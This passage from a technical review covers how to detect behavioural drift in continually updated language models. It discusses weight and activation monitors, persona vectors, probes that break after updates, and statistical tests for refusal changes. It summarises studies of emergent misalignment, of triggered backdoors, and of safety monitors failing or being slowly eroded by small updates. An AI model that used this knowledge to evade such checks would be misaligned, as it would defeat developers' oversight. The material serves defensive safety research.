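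The number of entries in F is the square of the number of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion parameters. Elastic weight consolidation, the training penalty described earlier, therefore keeps only the diagonal. It adds (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,A)² to the loss, where θ_A holds the parameters after the earlier task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty treats each parameter separately, so it misses cases where two changes cancel out. For example, it would penalise the harmless step in the direction (−2, 1).

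A developer can calculate ΔθᵀFΔθ without storing F, but this still requires the validation inputs and the model's derivatives. Anyone who has both models can run them on those inputs and get the actual divergence, however large the update. The formula is more useful during training, when the developer wants to discourage a change before making it.

Long training runs can take a model well beyond the range where a local approximation holds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines three models that were trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice and began to behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The weight changes were almost perpendicular, at about 89.8 degrees, to the direction that raises a score for misaligned answers fastest from the starting parameters, θ₀. Even the first step of training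 on harmless chat pointed closer to that direction. An angle so close to 90 degrees is unsurprising for a long path through some ten billion dimensions, but it means the slope at θ₀ was little help in predicting where training would lead.

### What experiments have found

An early systematic comparison of the two distances came from Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*. They defined the distance between two networks as the average squared difference between their outputs on the same inputs:

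‖f − g‖² ≈ (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|²

They trained a small image classifier, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They saved the network as training went on and measured how far its parameters had moved from one update to the next, from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next, and from their starting values.

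The same amount of parameter movement changed the outputs more early in training than later. The ratio between the two stabilized only once the test error stopped improving, around epoch 60. For most of training, epochs with more parameter movement tended to have less change in the outputs. The parameters' distance from their starting point was a better guide because it rose with the change in outputs, although the relationship shifted during training. Benjamin and colleagues found similar trends with handwritten digits.

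They also found that a few hundred inputs were usually enough to estimate the output distance to within a few percent, though comparing successive epochs took nearly a thousand. A small validation set may therefore be enough to estimate the average distance over typical images, but it may include none of the rare inputs that matter for safety.

In another experiment, Benjamin and colleagues used a comparison similar to the one with θ₀, but as a training penalty. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned eight versions of the digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The researchers stored 1,024 earlier examples with the network's original outputs, and penalised later departures from those outputs. The network remembered the first task better with this penalty than with elastic weight consolidation or simple retraining on the stored examples. Synaptic intelligence,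 another method that protects important parameters, did better still.

These networks were tiny by today's standards, but later work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the share of weights that changed consistently tracked forgetting, but forward KL on the new task's inputs did. A curve based on KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small digit-classifying network.

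Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for safety in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, some on harmful material, and saved each one repeatedly during training. They called a saved version dangerous if a judge model rated more than 6% of its answers misaligned. They fitted statistical models to predict misalignment from various measurements, and tested these predictors on 468 saved versions trained on data not used in the fitting.

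When the detector measured only the overall size of the weight update, it missed 50.2% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms on 16.7% of the safe ones. When it measured the size of the update in each layer separately, it missed 17.1% and raised false alarms on 10.8%. Parameter distance therefore carries some information about safety, especially when measured layer by layer, but as a single number it was close to useless for this purpose.

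### Reading the weight difference

Besides measuring the size of θₜ − θ₀, a developer can look at its direction, which may show what the model has learned. In the linear example, only the weight on the product feature differs, whether or not any validation input mentions the product.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed this idea into a monitor. When a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, changing W by ΔW changes the result by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into separate directions and ranks them by how much they contribute to the change. Zhong and Raghunathan kept the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. Their software records the range over which ordinary inputs activate each direction and flags any input that falls outside that range.

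They tested it on models with planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In nine setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered answers, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs. Results varied more for three models whose developers had trained them to forget certain topics, with the monitor recognising between 36% and 95% of the relevant questions. Unlike a validation set, the monitor needs no examples of the new behaviour. But it works best on a strong, narrow change, and thousands of small lessons from different users may not produce such a change.

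A different approach is to compare an update with a known bad one. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, trained one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracted the second copy's parameters from the first's. The difference is a direction in parameter space that represents the trait. They measured the angle between an "evil" direction and the weight changes from other training runs. Apart from a few odd cases, they could tell which runs had caused emergent misalignment without having to find a prompt on which the model misbehaved. They call the method crude and doubt that a single, possibly unreliable measure of evilness is of much practical use.

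*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) sets the more ambitious goal of a system that can answer any plain-language question about how two versions of a model differ. The tests so far focus on simple updates that a single answer can fully describe.

Outputs are still worth checking, because *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that methods based on weights, on activations and on outputs each missed changes that another kind of method caught.

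### Reading the activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes from a particular input on the way to its output, so unlike parameters, they vary with the input. Comparing the activations of θ₀ and θₜ still requires inputs, but they might not need to be ones that trigger the changed behaviour.

Minder and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, the words often named the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, they were about cookery. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the training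 more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

The trace mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. This is a problem for monitoring a product that learns from its users, because their requests are likely to cover many topics.

A developer who knows which traits matter can look for them directly using persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the direction in which a model's activations shift when it displays a trait such as sycophancy. The developer can watch the trait develop by measuring how far training moves the activations along that direction.

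Nghiem and colleagues extended the method to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions. They then ran every saved version of the model on the same 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

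A detector based on these seven numbers missed 4 of the 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A detector based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% and raised false alarms on 25.5%. The method also compares versions on a fixed set of inputs, but it compares activations instead of outputs. Its prompts never mention the traits, so it can detect a change without a prompt that provokes bad behaviour.

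The size of the shift alone was a poor guide here too. In a control experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or sensible answers. Training on the sensible answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. The detector could still usually distinguish the two cases, because the seven traits had changed in different proportions.

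The detector needs labelled examples of dangerous and safe training runs, and it doesn't always transfer to new models or training methods. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to runs that changed all the parameters instead of a small adapter, it missed about 22% of the dangerous versions. It missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter model it had not been calibrated on, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

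### Checking whether safety mechanisms survive

Barez's article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes going further and looking for the mechanism behind a safety behaviour. A behavioural test shows whether the model refuses a harmful request. Barez would check whether the parts of the network that produce the refusal are still there after the last million updates, and calls this differential interpretability. The article compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine modifies itself.

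Barez gives three reasons why this could work better than testing behaviour. Checking 50 known features is easier than searching an enormous space of possible prompts. The check might take little enough compute to run on every batch of updates. And a mechanism might deteriorate before the model's answers change, which would give the developer an early warning. Barez acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet.

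Evidence on early warning is mixed. Across 24 dangerous runs, Nghiem and colleagues' detector raised the alarm before misaligned answers passed the 6% limit in only 4, at the same point in 16, and afterwards in 4. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a reasoning model whose internal readings changed while its answers hardly did.

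The proposal also depends on safety having an identifiable place in the network. Some studies locate refusal in a small part of the weights and a single direction in the activations. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out that this account is contested because other researchers could not cleanly separate safety from general ability. If the same components serve both, it may be hard to draw up a list of 50 features to watch.

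### When the monitor itself goes out of date

Some deployed systems already use a small classifier, called a probe, to check the model's activations for signs of harmful requests or private data. Developers train the probe on one version of the model, and a later update can change the probe's results even if the model's outputs stay the same. In the two-parameter model, the move from (2, 1) to (1, 2) leaves the output for x = 1 at 2 but doubles the inner value max(0, bx) from 1 to 2. A probe that flags inner values above 1.5 would now flag this input, which it did not flag before.

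In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often probes fail in practice. Duan used two models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, and probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private data and refusal. Duan trained the probes on the original models and retested them unchanged after each of twelve kinds of update to the models, which made 2,520 combinations. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

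After quantization, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and in about one case in seven the probe became too inaccurate to use. Large drops were most common in probes for private data (57% of all cases) and least common in probes for refusal (8%).

The updated models usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. New probes trained on these models recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs both versions of the model on the same inputs, learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only two models and one of the four probes was trained on artificial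 examples.

AUC can also miss a serious failure, because it only measures whether the probe ranks examples correctly, and a working monitor also needs a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to later public versions of the same models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 would have met Duan's criteria.

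The rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons. Most of these involved the step from a raw model to one trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than a routine update. In one comparison between two releases of a chat model, the probe instead flagged too few prompts, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the average rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. To find out how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, the developer also needs a stored, labeled set of harmful prompts.

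## How large must a difference be before it counts as real?

If a developer runs the validated model twice on the same prompts, the two runs usually differ a little. A comparison with the updated model will therefore show some difference even if the update changed nothing. Before acting on a result, the developer has to know how much difference noise alone produces.

### Where the noise comes from

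Much of the variation between runs comes from the random sampling of answers, so even an unchanged model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next.

The same model can answer the same question differently because computers round as they calculate. Rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the chips, the software and the other requests on the server. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. This happens even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 benchmark questions, then ran it again without changing its parameters. When they repeated the run exactly, 1.3% of the answers changed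 from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With different serving software, fewer chips or an older type of chip, 2.4% to 2.8% did.

An AI judge may also grade the same answer differently the second time. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), a judge rated a fifth of the answers twice on a seven-point scale. The two ratings matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than a point. This inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance when Kaplan compared two versions of a model, so adding prompts would have improved precision more than using a more consistent judge. If a judge is equally lenient with both versions, the leniency cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. But the comparison will still miss changes that the judge can't recognise.

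The last source of noise is the choice of validation inputs. Another 1,000 equally suitable prompts would give a slightly different result, but rerunning the same prompts can't reveal that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise, and calls the variation from sampling answers prediction noise. A developer can ignore data noise only if these exact prompts are all that matters, as in a driving test with published questions. A validation set normally represents a much larger range of requests. The usual formulas treat it as a random sample from that range, and they can't correct for a type of request that nobody included.

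### What comparing probabilities removes

Comparing the two models' output probabilities directly removes the sampling noise and the judge's errors, because neither model samples an answer for the judge to grade. The numerical noise and the choice of inputs still affect the comparison. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the probabilities of its first output token kept fluctuating around their averages.

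*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. If the model answers each question once, sampling causes two-thirds of the variance in its score. Averaging two sampled answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. Scoring each question by the model's probability of answering correctly removes all of the sampling variance.

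Probabilities are less useful when a model reasons at length before answering, because no single token determines the answer. Sampling noise also returns if the developer compares the models on a fixed text that is itself a sampled answer.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

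### The null comparison

The most direct way to measure the noise is a null comparison, which runs the whole test on two samples from one unchanged model, so any difference it finds is noise.

Distances need this check more than rates do. Random changes in a refusal rate average out to zero over many pairs of runs, but total variation can't be negative, so when the true distance is zero, noise can only raise the estimate. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.8, and each run samples ten answers. The refusal frequencies in two runs of this model will differ by about 0.14 on average, although the true total variation is zero. A developer unaware of this could mistake 0.14 for a serious change.

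One null comparison gives only a rough idea of the noise. The developer can repeat it 1,000 times and use the value that only 5% of the results exceed as the noise floor. 5% of tests on an unchanged model will then be false alarms. The p-value of a measured difference is the share of null results that are at least as large.

If that many extra runs are impractical, a permutation test can reuse the existing answers. For each prompt, the software pools both models' answers and randomly splits them into two groups of the original size. It then recalculates the difference between the models. If the update changed nothing, it doesn't matter which model wrote which answer, so the shuffled results show what differences noise would produce.

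Kaplan's experiment included null comparisons, in which there should be no difference to find. The unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and Kaplan compared every modified version with the average of the two ratings. The two sets of ratings differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.08, so the test detected no difference. Kaplan also tested a faster way of generating text that, in theory, doesn't change the output distribution. This second test exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

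In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea when an operator replaces an agent's underlying model. Across 5,760 runs of a workplace-compliance test with three models, they counted a difference as drift only if its confidence interval excluded zero and it was larger than the difference between two sessions with the same model. Some but not all of the replacements passed.

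A null comparison has to include every kind of noise that the real comparison includes. If the updated model runs on newer chips than the validated model did, two null runs on the old chips will underestimate the noise. It is simpler to run both versions on the same hardware and software.

### Why the answers should be compared in pairs

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 prompts. The validated model refuses 950 and the updated model 935.

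| | Updated model refuses | Updated model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated model refuses | 923 | 27 | 950 |
| Validated model complies | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

If the developer treats these as two unrelated samples, the average refusal rate is 0.9425 and the standard error of the difference (its typical size from noise alone) is

√(2 × 0.9425 × 0.0575 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0104

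The measured difference, 0.015, is 1.44 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Noise this large would be unremarkable.

This calculation allows for the possibility that one model happened to get easier prompts, which can't have happened here because the prompts were the same. The test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses only the 39 prompts on which the models differ. If the update had no effect on the overall refusal rate, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b changes from refusal to compliance and c in the other direction, the test statistic is

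(b − c)² / (b + c) = (27 − 12)² / 39 ≈ 5.77

and the p-value is about 0.016. Kübler and colleagues recommend calculating the coin-toss probability exactly. For 27 or more heads in 39 tosses it is 0.012, or 0.024 if the developer would be equally interested in a change in the other direction. By any of these figures the fall in refusals is hard to put down to chance.

Sampling answers doesn't invalidate the test, since random variation in an unchanged model produces as many changes in one direction as in the other. But it does make the test less sensitive. If 58 prompts had moved to compliance and 43 to refusal, the net loss would still be 15 refusals, but the p-value would be about 0.14. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can confirm is about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this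 to 8, and also averaging over many answers to reduce the noise lowers it to between 2 and 4.

McNemar's test, like a comparison of accuracy, misses changes that cancel out. In Kübler and colleagues' experiment, an 8-bit version of the Llama model changed 8.7% of the scores with no measurable loss of accuracy. That is several times the 1.3% to 2.8% they found in runs of the unchanged model, so the 8-bit version's behaviour had changed. They conclude that counting changed answers is a poor way to detect a worse model, which is fair if accuracy is the concern, but a developer monitoring safety would want to know which answers changed.

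### Confidence intervals, paraphrases and groups

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of changes that fit the data. The paired standard error in the refusal example is √((0.039 − 0.015²)/1,000), or 0.0062, so the 95% interval for the fall is 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

This assumes that the 1,000 prompts are independent, but developers often write several paraphrases of one request, and a model that starts complying with one will probably comply with the others. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

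If the 1,000 prompts are really 100 requests, each in ten versions, and the changes within a request have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9ρ. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the standard error from 0.0062 to 0.0104 and returns the p-value to 0.15, so the gain from pairing is lost. Resampling whole requests when calculating the interval corrects for this. Kaplan did so in the later study of drift, which used six paraphrases of each question.

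If a developer separately tests 20 independent groups of prompts at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this and handles clusters and sample sizes.

Kübler and colleagues compare ways of combining the groups into one decision. Pooling all the changes works best when the damage is spread across groups. When the damage may be confined to one group, they calculate how many standard errors each group's changes are from an even split and take the largest value. They then repeatedly simulate coin tosses for all the groups to see how large that maximum gets by chance. In a safety monitor, the second method naturally complements an overall average.

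### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. If the true fall in refusals were 1.5 points, a test on 1,000 prompts like those in the example would detect it about two-thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common target, would take about 1,360 prompts.

Miller's general formula for a paired test is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

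Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting, ω² is the variance between prompts in the true difference, σ² is the sampling variance of each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per prompt. The z terms set the error rates and add up to about 2.8 for 5% false alarms and 80% power. If the models' probabilities are available, the σ terms disappear. With ω² = 1/9, detecting a three-point change then takes 2.8² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 prompts, and halving δ quadruples that number.

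*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that does such calculations automatically whenever a developer submits a new version of a model. The developer writes a condition using the accuracies of the old and new models and the share of predictions on which they differ, then chooses an error tolerance ε and an allowed failure probability δ. The system calculates how many test examples this requires.

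Its basic method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the results are distributed. Estimating one share to within a percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) = 9.21 / 0.0002 ≈ 46,000 examples

For the share of predictions that differ, these examples need no labels.

A change in accuracy does require labels, but Renggli and colleagues found a way to save most of them. If the models differ on at most 10% of their predictions, their scores are identical on the other 90%, so the difference has a small variance. Another bound, Bennett's inequality, takes advantage of this:

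n = ln(4/δ) / (p · h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

With p = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this gives about 21,900 examples. Only the tenth on which the models disagree, 2,188 examples, need labels, and labeling them takes about three hours at five seconds each. The sample is larger than Miller's because the tolerance is one point instead of three and the guarantee is much stronger. It is large enough for a single comparison, but testing one update after another on the same examples requires a larger set.

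Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive versions of an emotion classifier from a competition with 5,509 test examples. Those examples were enough to compare the versions to within two points with 99.8% reliability, whereas the basic method would have needed 44,268.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest shrinking the test by dropping questions whose results rarely change. In one large benchmark, nearly half the questions gave the same result across ten noisy runs. Removing them kept about 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit compression. This makes sense for accuracy but is dangerous for a safety set, because requests that the validated model refuses every time would be among the first removed, and a change in those refusals would be the most alarming.

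### Showing that a change is small

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that the model stayed the same. Suppose that in a set of only 100 prompts, three move from refusal to compliance and one moves the other way. The p-value is 0.63, but the 90% interval for the change in refusal rate runs from roughly a one-point rise to a five-point fall, so the model could be refusing five fewer prompts in every hundred.

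An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least x, and checks whether the data rule this out. The developer chooses x in advance and calculates the 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −x and x, the data support the conclusion that the change is no larger than x. The risk of reaching this conclusion when the change is actually larger is at most 5%.

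In the example with 1,000 prompts, the 90% interval for the fall runs from 0.5 to 2.5 points. The models are therefore equivalent to within three points but not to within two. They are also significantly different. Both results can hold because the fall is real and probably smaller than three points.

Kaplan's quality study set the threshold, x, at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale before the experiment began. A 4-bit version of one model met this standard, but 3-bit versions did not. With 220 prompts, the 95% interval was about ±0.11 points. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would have taken about 1,100 prompts. The developer can therefore work out in advance how many prompts a stricter claim needs and decide whether to use that many.

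### Do two services give the same outputs?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who want to know whether a service runs the model it advertises, or whether the model has changed since last month.

The test needs only samples of text. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first model's answers, plus the average within the second's, minus twice the average between the two. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. Gao and colleagues calculate the p-value from 1,000 simulated null comparisons or from a permutation test.

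The test used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and about ten answers to each, of up to 50 tokens. With false alarms held at 5%, it had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the prompts were not. Audits of 31 commercial services running four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each, found that 11 gave outputs that differed from those of the published parameters.

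The similarity score can miss differences between models because it counts the words at each position separately. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, dangerous" the other half, while another answers "yes, dangerous" and "no, safe" equally often. Every word is equally common at its position in both models, so the statistic is zero, although the models never give the same answer.

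Later tests differ mainly in the access they require:

- The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, takes one answer per prompt from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor ranks this answer among about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the two are the same, every rank is equally likely.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) also needs one answer per prompt, but scores it directly with the claimed model's probabilities, so the auditor doesn't have to generate answers for comparison.
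- *AgentProv* (2026) compares which of several equivalent tools a model chooses. A service's hidden instructions can change a model's wording without changing this choice.

Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method is much more sensitive. They send a service the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities reported for the most likely tokens. They then run a permutation test on the average probabilities. On 290 altered copies of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and it detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes made through small adapters were harder to detect with every method. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146. The researchers also followed 189 live services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, though none of the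 providers they contacted confirmed one.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only about a quarter of the services they could reach reported probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the parameters can change which token the model outputs, so a few sampled tokens are enough to detect it. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

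### A real difference and a harmful one

A customer of such a service wants to know whether the model has changed at all, but the developer of a learning model already knows that it has, because each update alters the parameters. With enough prompts and a sensitive enough test, almost every update will produce a statistically significant difference, even one that only makes the model better at formatting tables. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained just 39% of the variation in how much the services' programming accuracy differed.

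A statistical threshold depends on the noise and the number of prompts. It doesn't measure how a change in the model's behavior affects users, so a threshold based on harm has to be set separately. Suppose the validated model refuses all 20 malware requests in a set and the updated model complies with three. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25, which is far from significant, but three working pieces of malware are a good reason to hold the update and collect more answers to those prompts.

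The confidence interval can be checked against both thresholds. If the developer decides that refusals can fall by at most three points without putting users at risk, the 95% interval in the main example, from 0.3 to 2.7 points, is entirely below the limit. If the limit is two points, the interval includes values on both sides of it, and the result is undecided. Renggli and colleagues' system labels this case "unknown", and the developer must choose beforehand whether to count it as a pass or a failure.

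## How do small changes add up over many updates?

A series of updates can change a model drastically even if each one passes a comparison with the version before it. Suppose a model refuses malware requests 99% of the time, and each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. The forward KL between consecutive versions never exceeds 0.001 nats, far below the budget of 0.05 used earlier. After 100 updates, the model refuses only 49% of the time, and its forward KL from the original is 0.66 nats.

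A model's skills can also decline over many updates. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) describes training LLaMA-3.1-8B on a shuffled collection of 10,000 documents, a few at a time. The model's performance on related questions first improved, then declined. The researchers suggest that accumulated parameter changes caused the decline. Performance kept improving with a method that stored each document's update separately and applied only the relevant updates to each question.

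### Previous version or original version?

A developer can compare the updated model, θₜ, with the previous version, θₜ₋₁, to measure the effect of the latest update, or with the validated model, θ₀, to measure cumulative drift.

The previous version, θₜ₋₁, is a better reference than the tested version, θ₀, for finding a sudden fault. Suppose the model's answers to 20 of 100 validation prompts have changed since the safety tests, and the developer has accepted those changes. If the next update makes the model wrongly stop refusing one of the other 80 prompts, disagreement with θ₀ rises from 20% to 21%, which is easy to overlook. That lost refusal is the only difference from θₜ₋₁, and the developer knows which update caused it.

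Slow drift and recoveries show up only when the developer compares the latest model with the original, θ₀. For example, if one update removes a refusal and the next restores it, the developer sees two large changes between neighbouring versions, but the latest model agrees with θ₀ again.

The drift statistic of Abbas and colleagues and the gate of Ariq and Shahid both use the previous version as their reference, though Ariq and Shahid advise developers to track drift from a stable reference as well. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires a new version to improve on the current one in at least one main objective and to stay within a set margin of a fixed reference on every protected capability.

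### Why the drift can grow with the square of the number of updates

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, give a simple example of how far the two measurements can diverge. Their paper concerns robot models that turn random noise into movements, and the example describes a distribution that shifts a little with every update. After k updates it is a bell curve with mean kv and standard deviation 1 in every direction, where v is the shift per update. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so

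KL between neighbours = ‖v‖²/2

KL from the start after K updates = K²‖v‖²/2

If the KL between consecutive versions is 0.01 nats, each update moves the mean by ‖v‖, about 0.14 standard deviations. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved 14 standard deviations, and the KL from the start is 100² × 0.01 = 100 nats. The first and last distributions barely overlap, even though the KL between consecutive versions is still 0.01 nats.

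This result assumes that every update shifts the mean in the same direction. If each update shifts it by the same amount but in an independent random direction, the squared distance grows on average only in proportion to K, and the divergence after 100 updates is about 1 nat. If every second update reverses the one before it, the divergence after 100 updates is zero. The divergence between neighbouring versions is the same in all three cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which is happening. A constant incentive, such as users rewarding a model for giving way, is more likely to produce shifts in the same direction.

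Lu and colleagues also tracked both kinds of drift. They trained small networks for 60 rounds to choose the noise for a robot model, and ran each saved version on the same 500 observations. In one setting, the average shift in output between neighbouring versions was 0.171 in the first five rounds and 0.205 in the last ten, so the outputs were not stabilising.

### What a limit on each update guarantees

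A limit on each update does give some guarantee about the total, but a weak one. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from the first model to the third is at most the distance from the first to the second plus that from the second to the third. This holds because |p(y) − r(y)| ≤ |p(y) − q(y)| + |q(y) − r(y)| for every output y. Pinsker's inequality then converts each update's KL, κₜ, into a limit on its total variation. For a series of T updates,

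TV(p₀, p_T) ≤ Σ TV(pₜ₋₁, pₜ) ≤ Σ √(κₜ/2)

At 0.01 nats per update, each update adds √0.005, or about 0.071, to the bound on total variation. The bound reaches 0.99 after 14 updates and 1.06 after 15. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information from the 15th update on. A model updated every minute would reach that point in 15 minutes.

When the model drifts steadily, the bound isn't much larger than the actual change. In the bell-curve example, the total variation after 14 updates is 0.68. If the updates went in independent random directions, it would be only about 0.2.

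Ariq and Shahid derive a version of the bound for agents, which limits how much the average reward per step can change in a task with H steps. Each update adds √(Hκₜ/2) to the bound, so with 20 steps and κₜ = 0.01 nats per update, the bound becomes uninformative after three updates.

To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1 over 100 updates, the developer would have to limit each update to 0.000002 nats. It is much easier to run θ₀ and the latest model on the validation set and measure the total directly.

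Adding up the KL values from each update doesn't work, because KL does not obey the triangle inequality. Two steps of 0.01 nats in the bell-curve example give 0.04, not 0.02. The error can be larger when a behaviour disappears in stages. Suppose the chance that a model recommends seeing a doctor falls from 10% to 1%, and then to one in a million. The two forward KLs are 0.14 and 0.08 nats, which add up to 0.23, but the forward KL from the first model to the last is 1.06. The model already gave this advice rarely before the second update, so losing it almost entirely added little to that update's KL, which is an average over the earlier model's outputs. KL does add up over the steps of a single task, as in the earlier example of an agent deleting files, because the same two models are compared throughout.

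### Bio-creep

Drug trials have the same problem, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial checks that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. If each drug that passes becomes the standard for the next trial, treatment can slowly get worse without any drug failing its trial.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same could happen to diagnostic software. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only fixed algorithms, but it was considering rules that would let manufacturers release updates without a separate review each time.

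They simulated a classifier with two measures of quality: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if neither measure fell more than five percentage points below the reference and at least one improved. They tried several approval rules:

- "Reset" compares each new version with the latest approved one.
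- "Baseline" compares it with the original.
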